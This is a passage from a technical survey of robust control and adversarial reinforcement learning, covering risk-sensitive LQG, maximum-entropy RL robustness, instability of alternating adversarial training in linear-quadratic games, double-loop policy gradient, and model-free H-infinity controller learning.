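−(1/β) log(1 − β).

The tilted distribution is again normal with mean 0, but its variance is s = 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.5 the adversary doubles the variance, which raises the expected cost to 2. The relative entropy is ½(s − 1 − log s) = 0.153, so the penalty is 4 × 0.153 = 0.61. Subtracting the penalty from the expected cost gives 1.39, which matches the formula. At β = 0.9 the worst variance is 10 and the value is 2.56.

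At β = 1 the value is infinite, because raising the variance to s gives an expected cost of s and a penalty of s − 1 − log s, and the difference, 1 + log s, grows without bound as s increases. Capping the relative entropy would keep the value finite. With a cap of 0.153 and no penalty, the largest variance the adversary can choose is 2, which gives an expected cost of 2. A robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty sets limit relative entropy at each step applies this kind of cap.

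### The same critical level as in H-infinity control

If the adversary only shifts the mean of standard normal noise by v, the relative entropy is v²/2, so the penalty is (2/β)(v²/2) = v²/β. When β = 1/γ², this equals γ²v², the same penalty as in the soft-constrained game.

For a linear system with quadratic cost and standard normal noise, the tilted distribution at each step is also normal. Its mean is w°, the disturbance found earlier by completing the square, and its covariance is (I − βDᵀPD)⁻¹. The covariance is finite and positive only if γ²I − DᵀPD is positive definite, which is the condition S > 0 from the game. The risk-sensitive problem therefore breaks down at the critical level γ*, where β = 1/γ*².

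Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, set out the correspondence in full. The best gain for the exponential cost equals the game's gain K*, and a robustly stabilising gain K has a long-run cost per step of

−γ² log det(I − γ⁻²P_K DDᵀ),

where P_K is the worst-case cost matrix of the H-infinity game. Setting P_K = D = 1 recovers the formula for the single noise variable. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem contains an H-infinity constraint that nobody has written down, because the cost is finite only for gains whose closed-loop norm is below 1/√β. Glover and Doyle had connected the exponential cost with H-infinity control in 1988.

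For the one-number system with γ = 1.44, β is 0.48. The table compares the ordinary average cost per step with the risk-sensitive cost for four of the gains used earlier.

| Gain K | Average cost | Risk-sensitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.83 | infinite |
| −5.20 (LQR) | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| −5.50 (game) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| −6 (H-infinity optimum) | 0.83 | 1.06 |

Simulation would be a poor way to discover the infinite cost at K = −4.6, because every run has a finite cost and so every sample average of exp(βC/2) is finite.

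The correspondence also explains why a criterion about noise protects against errors in the model. The adversary can make the mean of the noise depend on the state, whereas the noise in LQG is independent. Noise with mean ex has the same average effect as an error of De in A, and the adversary incurs a penalty of γ²e²x² at that step. But this adversary can also choose again at every step, so the earlier caution about fixed parameters still applies.

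The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the same relative-entropy penalty to describe households and policymakers who do not fully trust their own models. The penalty's coefficient measures how much misspecification these agents fear.

### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds α times the entropy of the policy's action distribution to the reward at each step. SAC, the standard learner in Nakanishi and colleagues' comparison, works this way. The entropy bonus keeps the policy random, and researchers had long observed that such policies cope well with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove two results about this robustness in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, one much stronger than the other.

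The stronger result concerns errors in the reward. It takes α = 1 and lets the adversary replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

E_π [ Σₜ log Σ_u exp(r(xₜ, u) − r̃(xₜ, u)) ] ≤ ε,

where the inner sum runs over the available actions (an integral if the actions are continuous). The worst expected reward over this set equals the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy, up to a constant. The proof needs a finite reward and a policy that gives every action some probability. The set depends on the policy, because the average runs over the states that the policy visits.

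The uncertainty set makes sense only if it contains the original reward. With n actions, setting r̃ = r in the constraint gives log n per step, so ε must be at least that large. By the inequality that gave the duality above, a policy's worst-case reward is its expected reward plus its entropy minus ε. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a single choice between rewards of 2 and 1. With ε = log 2, always choosing the better action earns 2 normally and 1.31 in the worst case. The maximum-entropy policy chooses that action with probability 0.73, earning 1.73 normally and 1.62 in the worst case.

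The result on transition errors is only a lower bound, and it applies to a different reward from the one in training. To get a guarantee for a reward r, one has to train on the pessimistic reward

(1/T) log r(x, u) + the entropy of the next state given x and u,

where T is the episode length. The theorem requires r to be positive and the entropy of the dynamics to be finite. Computing the second term generally requires some knowledge of the dynamics, although it is a constant, and one can drop it, when the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state plainly that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

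The set of dynamics in this theorem is also unusual. It contains the models p̃ for which the sum over time of

log Σ p(x′|x, u) / p̃(x′|x, u), with the inner sum over all u and x′,

is at most ε on average. For a finite problem with n actions and m states, the training model itself scores log(nm) per step. The value that Eysenbach and Levine derive for ε is, per step, the entropy of the action plus that of the next state, and this reaches log(nm) only if both are uniformly random. At that value the set generally excludes the very model on which the policy trained. They acknowledge that their set differs from those of H-infinity control and from limits on relative entropy, and that the method may not be robust to either.

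In the linear-quadratic case, the action value is quadratic in u, and its curvature does not depend on the state. The best random policy is therefore a normal distribution centred on −Kx with the same spread in every state, and the entropy bonus adds only a constant to the value. Unlike the exponential cost, the entropy bonus leaves K equal to the ordinary LQR gain for every α, so it does not change the margin against errors in A.

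The experiments favour maximum-entropy learning more than the theory does. On tasks with altered masses, it did at least as well with a large α as Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust methods. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both almost always succeeded when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary one had learned only one. Knowing several routes helps when an obstacle blocks one of them, a kind of robustness that a linear loop with a single target cannot show.

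An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse, that for any set of rewards there is a reward whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal against the worst member of the set. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

### From an uncertainty set to a penalty

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, starting with an uncertainty set and deriving the policy penalty that reproduces it exactly. If the transitions are known and the vector of reward errors in each state has Euclidean length at most a, the penalty is a‖π_x‖, where π_x is the vector of action probabilities in state x. This vector has length 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√n for a uniform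 policy over n actions, so the penalty favours randomising. The theorem also covers entropy regularisation, but only with an uncertainty set that depends on the policy. In that set, the adversary must add at least log(1/π_x(u)) to the reward of each action u, which is never negative, so it can only raise rewards. The set excludes the original reward for the same reason that Eysenbach and Levine's set does when ε = 0.

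For uncertain transitions, the sets are balls of radius b around the estimated probabilities in each state, independent across states. The penalty gains a second term,

δ b ‖V‖ ‖π_x‖,

which depends on the value function as well as on the policy. Derman and colleagues call the result twice regularised, and *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) builds on the same equality between robust and regularised values. The practical gain is speed, since a formula replaces the minimisation inside each Bellman update. On a 5 × 5 grid world, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds, against 54.8 seconds for the robust method, and the two gave the same values.

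The convergence proof places two upper limits on the radius b. The first is slightly below (1 − δ)/(δ√m) for m states, which is about 0.001 when δ = 0.99 and m = 100. The second is the minimum of an expression whose meaning Derman and colleagues call unclear. Because all the quantities in it are non-negative, this minimum is the smallest estimated transition probability out of the state. If the estimate gives any next state zero probability, the second limit is zero and the proof allows no transition uncertainty in that state. This happens for a robot that moves one cell at a time, because it cannot reach most cells in one step.

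The balls also contain vectors that are not probability distributions, because nothing requires the altered probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example with next-state values of 10, 6 and 0, a small error of length b can lower the expected next value by up to 11.7b, or by up to 7.1b if the probabilities must still sum to 1. Adding 100 to all three values raises the maximum loss to 183b without the sum constraint but leaves it at 7.1b with the constraint. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy in an ordinary discounted problem, but it can make this method far more cautious than the designer intended.

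## Why alternating training can destabilise a system

The robust Bellman equation and the exponential cost build the worst case into the protagonist's objective. RARL instead relies on a second learner to find the worst case, and the two learners take turns training. Zhang and colleagues ran this scheme on linear-quadratic systems, where the saddle point is known in advance. They gave both players exact gradients, with no sampling noise or neural networks. The scheme still destabilised the system in two different ways. Both occur in the one-number system used throughout, whose saddle point is K* = −5.4957 and L* = 0.8834.

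With u = −Kx and w = −Lx, each step multiplies the state by f = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. If f lies between −1 and 1, the total cost from x = 1 is

P = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − f²).

The numerator is the net cost of one step from x = 1, and the denominator approaches zero as the state decays more slowly. The protagonist lowers P by changing K, and the adversary raises it by changing L.

### An adversary with no best response

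Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the pair is stable with f = 0.63. The adversary improves L by natural gradient steps while K stays fixed. The cost from x = 1 rises from 36.7 at L = 0 to 51 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. It becomes infinite at L = 2.467, where f reaches 1. The gradient does not vanish before that point, so the updates do not settle at a value of L that keeps the loop stable.

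Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still crossed into the unstable region. A smaller step would only delay the crossing, because near the edge of that region the natural gradient grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance. Eventually one step is longer than that distance.

In LQR, the cost becomes infinite at the edge of the set of stabilising gains, which keeps a learner that minimises the cost inside the set. An adversary that maximises the cost moves towards this edge, and only the disturbance penalty can prevent that. If the penalty exceeds the other costs at the edge, the numerator of P is negative there, so P falls to minus infinity and the adversary moves away. At K = −4.6 and L = 2.467, the numerator is 22.16 − 12.62 = 9.54, so the penalty is too small.

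On this plant, the penalty dominates at both edges exactly when the normalised norm ‖T(K)‖∞ is below 1. At K = −4.6 the norm is 1.325, so the condition fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, if K is robustly stabilising, the adversary has a unique best response among its stabilising responses. They describe the condition as almost necessary. It is therefore unsafe to start from a gain that only stabilises the undisturbed system.

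Monitoring the total cost would not reliably reveal the problem. At K = −4.6 and L = 3.27, the penalty exactly offsets the other costs at every step, so the total is zero while the state grows by 12 per cent a step. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* explains that, in general, the cost can stay finite on an unstable loop if the growing part of the motion does not affect the net cost. This cannot happen in LQR with a positive definite Q.

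### A protagonist rewarded for large states

The second failure starts from a robustly stabilising gain, K = −6.6, whose norm is 0.953. Zhang and colleagues gave each player 100 updates per turn with a step size of 0.005. The adversary converged to its best response, L = −2.5606. The protagonist then trained against that fixed L, and the loop became unstable.

The cause is the adversary's penalty, which counts as income for the protagonist. It already made the net weight on the state negative at the saddle point, and with L = −2.5606 the weight falls much further:

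1 − 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ −12.6.

At every step, the protagonist receives a reward of 12.6x² and a control penalty of K²x². When the magnitude of K is below 3.55, the reward exceeds the penalty, and the gap grows with the size of the state. As K rises from −6.6, the cost from x = 1 falls from 54.1 to 12.5 at K = −5, 4.6 at K = −4 and −10.1 at K = −3.2, and it reaches minus infinity at K = −2.92, where f = 1. K stops being robustly stabilising at about −4.95, and above −3.78 it no longer stabilises the plant even without the adversary. Zhang and colleagues again found that a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ did not change the result if the updates continued long enough.

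The effect of the fixed disturbance also changes during the protagonist's turn. The disturbance shifts the next state by −0.384x. At K = −6.6 the undisturbed loop overshoots with a factor of −0.27, and the disturbance increases the overshoot, making the factor −0.65. When K rises above −6, the undisturbed factor becomes positive and the same disturbance pushes the state back toward zero, as if A were 2.32 instead of 2.7. The protagonist is then training on an easier plant than the real one, but only until the adversary changes the disturbance.

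Starting from the slightly better gain K = −6.5 only delays the failure. The adversary's best response is L = −1.66, and the protagonist's best stabilising reply is K = −4.31. This gain has a norm of 1.92, so the adversary's next problem has no solution, as at K = −4.6.

### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives the two players different amounts of training. The protagonist takes one small step at a time, and the adversary adapts fully before each of those steps:

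1. Start from a robustly stabilising gain K₀.
2. Hold Kₙ fixed and train the adversary from any stabilising L, such as L = 0, until it reaches its best response L(Kₙ).
3. Update the protagonist by a single natural gradient step against L(Kₙ).
4. Return to step 2 with the new gain.

In the inner loop, the adversary solves an LQR-like problem with a negative state weight, so the usual LQR argument for stability fails. A proof adapted from *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* shows that the inner updates stay stable if the step size is at most 1/(2‖Rw − DᵀP_{K,L}D‖), where P_{K,L} is the cost matrix for the current pair of gains. The distance from the adversary's gain to L(Kₙ) then shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.

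Once the adversary has finished, the protagonist's step has the same form as in LQR, with the matrix P̃ from the H-infinity game in place of P:

K ← K − 2ηG, where G = HK − BᵀP̃A and H = Ru + BᵀP̃B.

The step-size limit is η ≤ 1/(2‖H‖). Under this limit, if Kₙ is robustly stabilising, so is Kₙ₊₁. The main idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Keep P and P̃ at their values for the current gain and consider how

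F(K′) = Q + K′ᵀRuK′ + (A − BK′)ᵀP̃(A − BK′)

depends on a new gain K′. At the current gain, F equals P, by the worst-case cost equation. A natural gradient step changes F by

−4η Gᵀ(I − ηH)G,

which cannot be positive when the step size respects the limit. So F(K′) ≤ P, and the old matrix P serves as a certificate for the new gain. (Passing from ≤ to the strict inequality takes more work, for which Zhang and colleagues draw on the theory of mixed design.) For example, one step from K = −6.6 can lead to −5.78. There F is 35.7, well below the old P of 54.1.

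This argument has to replace the LQR barrier because the worst-case cost stays bounded as K approaches the limit. At K ≈ −4.95, where the norm reaches 1, the worst penalised cost from x = 1 is only about 48, but just beyond that point it is infinite. Hu and colleagues identify this lack of coercivity as a general obstacle when policy optimisation moves from LQR to robust control.

Starting from a robustly stabilising gain, the outer loop converges to K* at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of outer steps. Zhang and colleagues also show that convergence is faster near K*, and report that a Gauss-Newton step with η = ½ can make it superlinear there. With a single state and input, the largest permitted natural gradient step equals that Gauss-Newton step. The table compares this step with the alternating scheme when both players solve their problems exactly.

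| Starting gain | Gains under alternating best responses | Gains under the double loop |
|---|---|---|
| −5.20 (LQR) | −5.66, −5.41, −5.54, … (converges) | −5.53, −5.496 |
| −6.5 | −4.31, then the adversary has no best response | −5.72, −5.51, −5.496 |
| −6.6 | The protagonist has no best response | −5.78, −5.52, −5.496 |

Every gain the double loop produces has a robustness guarantee, so a designer can stop early and still have a usable controller. The guarantee depends on the adversary reaching its best response, which a finite training run only approximates. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (2024) makes the same assumption in its convergence proof, which treats the algorithm as gradient descent on the worst-case cost.

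### Repairing the starting gain

A designer who has only a stabilising gain K can first lower its H-infinity norm, ‖T(K)‖∞. Zhang and colleagues estimate the slope of this norm by comparing its values with one entry of K raised and then lowered by the same tiny amount from its current value. They then adjust K to reduce the norm and repeat until it is below 1. The norm is differentiable almost everywhere, and its corners caused no trouble in their simulations.

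Starting from K = −4.6 with a step size of 0.007, this takes roughly 55 steps on the one-number plant. Zhang and colleagues then switched to adversarial training, and K and L converged quickly to the saddle point even when each player made only one update per turn. In another example, they used random two-point estimates of the slope from noisy norm measurements. After the repair, all three training schemes they tried converged.

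The repair needs an initial stabilising gain and a way to compute or measure the norm. Zhang and colleagues leave a proof that it always succeeds to future work. The repair also changes what adversarial training contributes, because the controller already meets the H-infinity requirement once the norm drops below 1. Training after that point lowers the worst penalised cost, from about 48 to 34.0 on this plant.

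### Updating both players at once

Solving an inner problem before every outer step takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested schemes that need less. Training worked well from robustly stabilising starts when each player made one update per turn, and when both players updated simultaneously with the same step size. Without a robust start, some runs converged and others did not. Some runs with a robust start also failed when the adversary made several updates per turn but did not finish solving the inner problem, so more adversary training is not always safer unless it is completed.

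A calculation near the saddle point helps explain why small simultaneous steps work. Let k and l be small deviations from K* and L*, and let P and S be the matrices of the saddle-point solution. To first order, natural gradient steps give

k ← k − 2η[(Ru + BᵀPB)k + BᵀPD l],
l ← l + 2η[DᵀPB k − S l].

The two cross terms cancel in the sum of squares |k|² + |l|², and the other terms shrink the sum because Ru + BᵀPB and S are positive definite. Simultaneous updates therefore converge if they start close enough and the step size is small enough.

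Alternating best responses have no such protection. When the protagonist deviates by k, the adversary responds with l = S⁻¹DᵀPB k, and the protagonist then overcorrects by an amount that depends on how strongly P couples B and D. On the one-number plant, each round multiplies k by −0.51, so the first row of the table oscillates as it converges. Lowering the disturbance penalty to get more robustness makes S smaller and the adversary's reaction stronger, which makes this form of training less suitable. At Rw = 1.47, or γ = 1.21, the factor reaches −1. Below that level, alternating best responses move away from K* even when they start right beside it, although the saddle point exists down to γ* = 0.912.

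The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) shows that simultaneous policy gradient may fail to converge, even locally, in linear-quadratic games where each player has its own cost. In simulation, the players settled into cycles whose time average was not an equilibrium either. For such games, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in numerical experiments, policy iteration converged much faster than policy gradient and depended less on the initial policy.

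Alternating best responses can also be harmless. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024), the adversary chooses the noise covariance instead of a feedback law. Because the cost is linear in that covariance and the protagonist's best response is unique, the alternating scheme amounts to the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm, and it converges. This noise does not depend on the state, so the adversary cannot destabilise a stable loop.

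### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds to it. The double loop has this structure, with the protagonist as leader. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* describes its algorithms in these terms and proves that either player can lead, given a suitable starting point. If the leader uses quasi-Newton steps, convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step near the solution.

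An earlier paper, *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), made the adversary the leader. To keep large states from lowering the protagonist's cost, it projected L onto a set where the net state weight, Q − LᵀRwL, stays positive. This works only if the saddle point lies in that set. On the one-number plant, the net weight at L* is −0.62, so the proof does not apply.

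The choice of leader also affects how robust the controller is during training. When the adversary leads, each intermediate K is the best reply to one disturbance law and may be fragile, like the gain of −4.31 found above. When the protagonist leads, each intermediate K has to withstand its own worst disturbance. The protagonist also moves first in deployment, where the controller is fixed before the disturbances occur.

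Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, bring the leader-follower idea to neural networks. Training the adversary to completion before every update would be too slow, so the protagonist anticipates how the adversary will respond. If θ and ψ are the parameters of the protagonist and the adversary, f is the protagonist's return, and ψ* is the adversary's best response, the protagonist follows the total derivative

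df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) ∂f/∂ψ.

The linear-quadratic double loop needs only the first term, because the adversary has exactly the opposite objective and has finished training, which makes ∂f/∂ψ zero. Neither condition holds for Huang and colleagues, so they also need the second term. They estimate dψ*/dθ from second derivatives of the adversary's objective, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their method is guaranteed to converge only locally, under regularity conditions.

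They also change the adversary's objective. The new objective combines the protagonist's loss (weight α) with the return that a separately trained "oracle" agent can achieve under the same disturbances (weight 1 − α). At α = ½ the adversary maximises regret, the gap between the achievable return and the protagonist's return, so it gains nothing from making the task impossible.

In their highway-merging task, the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. Under the zero-sum objective, with three adversary updates per protagonist update, the adversary learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations. The protagonist's reward fell to the minimum and stayed there. This resembles the failure at K = −4.6, where nothing limited the adversary's gains. With the regret objective and the total-derivative update, the protagonist learned to change lanes and avoid the other car.

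That comparison changes both the objective and the update rule. A second experiment, on a lunar-landing task with delayed actions, keeps α = ½ and varies only the update rule. The total-derivative version trained more steadily and varied less between runs than either alternating single updates or the three-to-one schedule. The evidence comes from five random seeds per method on small tasks. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also found that Stackelberg training helped. It hypothesises that simultaneous updates make multi-agent learning unstable and that the non-smooth landscape of the adversarial penalty greatly amplifies this instability. The Stackelberg form makes the optimisation problem smoother.

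### Proofs and problems since 2020

Zhang and colleagues listed the global convergence of simultaneous updates and the extension to nonlinear systems as open questions. Later results mostly concern local behaviour or related games.

*Controlled-Minimax* (2026) treats the training process as a system to stabilise, and adds damping and feedback terms to simultaneous updates. Its proof tracks the squared speed at which the two players' parameters change. The cross terms cancel, as in the calculation above, and the speed decays exponentially if the damping exceeds a bound on the curvature of the objective. The linear-quadratic saddle point needs no added damping, because Ru + BᵀPB and S already provide it. The result is local and covers only the convergence of the parameters, not whether the resulting policy stabilises a machine.

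For games with finitely many states and actions, *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves convergence for a nested policy gradient method, in which one player again trains in an inner loop. The bounds are far too large to guide practice. The bound on the number of outer iterations grows as (1 − δ)^(−27.5), where δ is the discount factor, and this term alone is 10⁵⁵ when δ is 0.99.

Other guarantees apply to averages over training. According to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), when both players independently follow natural gradients in a zero-sum matrix game, their average policies approach equilibrium at a rate of O(1/√T) after T updates. Showing that the final policies also converge is harder. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also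 relies on average convergence, and pairs a best-responding adversary with a protagonist that changes slowly. Averages are less useful for feedback gains, because the average of two stabilising gains may not stabilise the system.

Some control researchers avoid training against a single frozen opponent. *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (2025) keeps the set of adversary strategies that the observed data have not ruled out, and computes a gain that stabilises the system against all of them. The set shrinks as data arrive. The gain may be suboptimal against the true opponent, but it cannot come to depend on one disturbance law the way the protagonist did against L = −2.5606. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) handles unknown dynamics with a certified algorithm and bounds its regret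 while learning. Both methods rely on linearity.

Nonlinear applications lack a comparable theorem. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains neural policies for a quadrotor on the H-infinity game, but notes that the saddle-point policy is known to match the H-infinity controller only under special conditions such as linearity.

Instability also persists in deep adversarial training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the states a simulated walker visited during training and found that a standard adversary kept pushing it into low, tilted and nearly motionless positions, from which it learned little. They also identify a cause that is absent from the linear-quadratic analysis. Modern actor-critic methods train two critics and use the lower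 estimate, which equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. Adversarial disturbances widen the gap, so the protagonist increasingly underestimates its expected return. Wu and colleagues add a penalty on the gap and weaken the adversary when the walker is close to falling. They report that the combination makes training steadier, but they do not prove that it converges.

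## Learning H-infinity controllers from data

A designer who knows A, B and D can compute the saddle point of the linear-quadratic game from the game Riccati equation. Control researchers have adapted reinforcement learning methods to find the saddle-point controller from measurements when these matrices are unknown. Some methods learn a value function and derive the gains from it, while others search over the gains directly.

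### Q-learning for the linear game

Q-learning estimates the action value, which in a game depends on the actions of both players. Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf (2007), in *Model-free Q-learning designs for linear discrete-time zero-sum games*, apply it to the game behind H-infinity control. For a linear plant the action value has the form

q(x, u, w) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu u − wᵀRw w + (Ax + Bu + Dw)ᵀP(Ax + Bu + Dw).

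This is a quadratic function of x, u and w, so a finite list of coefficients describes it. The coefficients mix A, B, D and P, and the learner never has to separate them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the plant, add random variation to u and w, and record x(t), u(t), w(t) and x(t+1).
2. For each recorded step, compute a target, which is the cost of that step plus the current estimate of q at the next state when both players use their current gains.
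3. Fit the coefficients of a new q to these targets by least squares.
4. Find the u and w at which the new q has zero slope in both directions. Both are linear in x and give the new gains K and L.
5. Return to step 2 until the gains stop changing.

For the one-number system with Rw = 2.0736, the estimate converges to

q = 248.6x² + 7.88u² − 1.31w² − 82.5xu − 27.5xw + 4.59uw.

Setting the two slopes to zero gives u = 5.50x and w = −0.88x, the saddle point found earlier. The coefficient of w² is −S, so the learner can also check, without a model, whether the disturbance penalty is high enough for the game to have a solution.

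The random variation in step 1 is essential. If u and w always followed their feedback laws exactly, every recorded step would give the same equation multiplied by x², leaving only one equation for six unknown coefficients. The variation does not bias the estimate, because q takes the actual inputs as its arguments.

The choice of controller that runs the plant during the recording also matters. Starting from q = 0, the procedure produces the gains 0, −1.02, −3.66, −5.17, −5.45 and −5.49. The first three do not stabilise the plant, so a learner that tried each new gain on a real machine would lose control of it immediately. Off-policy learning avoids this by reusing data from a different controller. *H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* uses one fixed policy to generate the data for all later updates, and the disturbance does not have to follow the adversary's current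 law.

Faster schemes fully evaluate each pair of gains before changing it. *Minimax Q-learning design for H control of linear discrete-time systems* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the policy iteration behind its method is Newton's method applied to the game Riccati equation, which explains why it converges quickly near the solution.

### What the data must contain

Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics*, collect data only once, from a continuous-time plant whose noise grows with the state and the control input. Over each short interval, the learner records how much every product of two state variables changes. It also records the time integrals of state-state, state-input, state-disturbance and input-input products.

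Each interval then gives one linear equation whose unknowns are P and three combinations of P with the plant matrices. The learner needs only these unknowns to compute the next gains. The current gains appear only as known multipliers, so the learner can insert new gains and solve again with the same data. The equations hold for expected values, so the learner has to average when the data are noisy.

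The algorithm starts with a disturbance gain of zero. An inner loop finds the best controller against the current disturbance gain, and an outer loop then updates that gain from P. The first controller is therefore optimal for the plant without an adversary, and P rises towards the game solution. The intermediate controllers have no robustness guarantee, unlike those from double-loop training, where the outer loop updates the protagonist.

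Estimation errors could accumulate over many rounds. Sun and Jia prove that if the error in each round is small enough, the result stays close to the saddle point. Cui and colleagues prove a similar property for a double-loop method by treating the learning algorithm as a dynamical system and the errors as disturbances. They also show that the number of inner iterations needed does not grow as the outer loop proceeds.

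A more practical difficulty is that both Q-learning and Sun and Jia's method need a record of the disturbance w. A simulator can supply this, but an aircraft in gusty air usually cannot. Cui and colleagues' model-free version works with unmeasured Gaussian noise. Data without a record of the noise can be enough in principle, because with Rw = γ²I the game Riccati equation depends on D only through DDᵀ, which is the covariance of the noise as it enters the state.

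If w is available, a designer could also estimate A, B and D and solve the Riccati equation. For a plant with four states, one input and one disturbance, these matrices have 24 entries in total. Each recorded step gives four equations, so without measurement noise, six steps with enough variation determine the matrices. The function q has 21 coefficients, and each step gives only one equation for them, so fitting q takes at least 21 steps. Q-learning therefore needs more data to reach the same controller for a small linear plant. Model-free methods are more attractive when a simulator's equations are inaccessible or when the controller must have a restricted structure that rules out the standard equations.

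They are also attractive for nonlinear plants, where the unknown is a whole function V. Luo, Wu and Huang extended off-policy learning to this case in *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design*. They use neural networks for the value function and the policies, and fit the weights by least squares to data that other policies may have generated. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) presents robust fitted value iteration, which needs a model but computes the worst perturbation of the state, action, observation or parameters in closed form from the slope of V. On a physical pendulum and a physical cart-pole with altered masses, the resulting policies were more robust than those from deep reinforcement learning or from the same algorithm without an adversary.

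Van der Schaft's theorem guarantees a gain bound if V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality at every state. Fitting a network makes the violations small at the sampled states, which is a weaker result.

### Mixed design and the missing barrier

Policy search adjusts the gain K directly. In mixed H2/H-infinity design, the learner lowers a bound on the average cost under white noise (the H2 part) while keeping the closed-loop norm below γ (the H-infinity part). Hu and colleagues use the objective

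J(K) = trace(P_K DDᵀ),

where P_K is the worst-case cost matrix from the bounded real lemma. The search runs over the robustly stabilising gains, and the minimiser is the game's gain K*.

Unlike the LQR cost, this objective can stay finite at the edge of the allowed set. The worst-case cost equation shows why. For the scalar system, the equation is quadratic in P. Its smaller root is the cost, and every value between the two roots is a certificate.

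| Gain K | Smaller root (the cost) | Larger root |
|---|---|---|
| −5.50 | 34.0 | 84.6 |
| −5.20 | 35.5 | 72.7 |
| −4.95 (the edge) | 48 | 48 |

The equation has no real root beyond the edge. No certificates remain there because the interval between the roots closes, which can happen while the cost is still moderate. A learner at K = −6.6, where the cost is 54.1, could lower its cost by jumping to a gain just inside the edge at −4.95, but a slightly longer jump would take it out of the set.

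Natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps avoid this. Hu and colleagues call the property implicit regularisation, meaning that the iterates stay in the allowed set without projection. As in the double-loop algorithm, the old matrix P still certifies the new gain if the natural gradient step is small enough. For Gauss-Newton, η ≤ ½ is sufficient.

The formula for the gradient shows why plain gradient descent is riskier:

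∇J(K) = 2[(Ru + BᵀP̃B)K − BᵀP̃A]Δ_K.

The factor Δ_K sums the size of the state over time under the loop's worst-case disturbance. In the scalar system, the state under this disturbance stops decaying at the edge of the allowed interval, so Δ_K grows without bound near the edge even though the cost stays finite. For any fixed step size η, a plain gradient step taken close enough to the edge overshoots the whole interval. The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates both divide out Δ_K, leaving a bracketed term that stays bounded.

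Starting from a robustly stabilising controller, both methods converge to K*. The squared size of the bracket, averaged over N steps, shrinks at the same O(1/N) rate as in the double loop. This is slower than the linear rate for LQR because gradient dominance may not hold over the whole set. If the disturbance acts in every direction of the state space, both methods converge linearly near K*, and Gauss-Newton with η = ½ converges quadratically there. Hu and colleagues report that policy search can be much faster than existing solvers on large systems, although those solvers also handle more general problems.

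### The corner in the H-infinity norm

Pure H-infinity design minimises the H-infinity norm itself over all stabilising gains. The norm rises to infinity at the edge of that set, so it again acts as a barrier. The difficulty now is that the norm is not smooth.

In the one-number system, the worst frequency switches at K = −6, and the normalised norm has a corner there, where its slope jumps from −0.39 to +0.18. The slope stays close to one of these two values however close K is to −6, so gradient descent with a fixed step size eventually jumps back and forth around the minimum. Near a smooth minimum, the gradient would shrink, which would shorten the steps and could be used to decide when to stop. With several inputs or disturbances, a corner can also appear at a single frequency, when the direction of greatest amplification switches.

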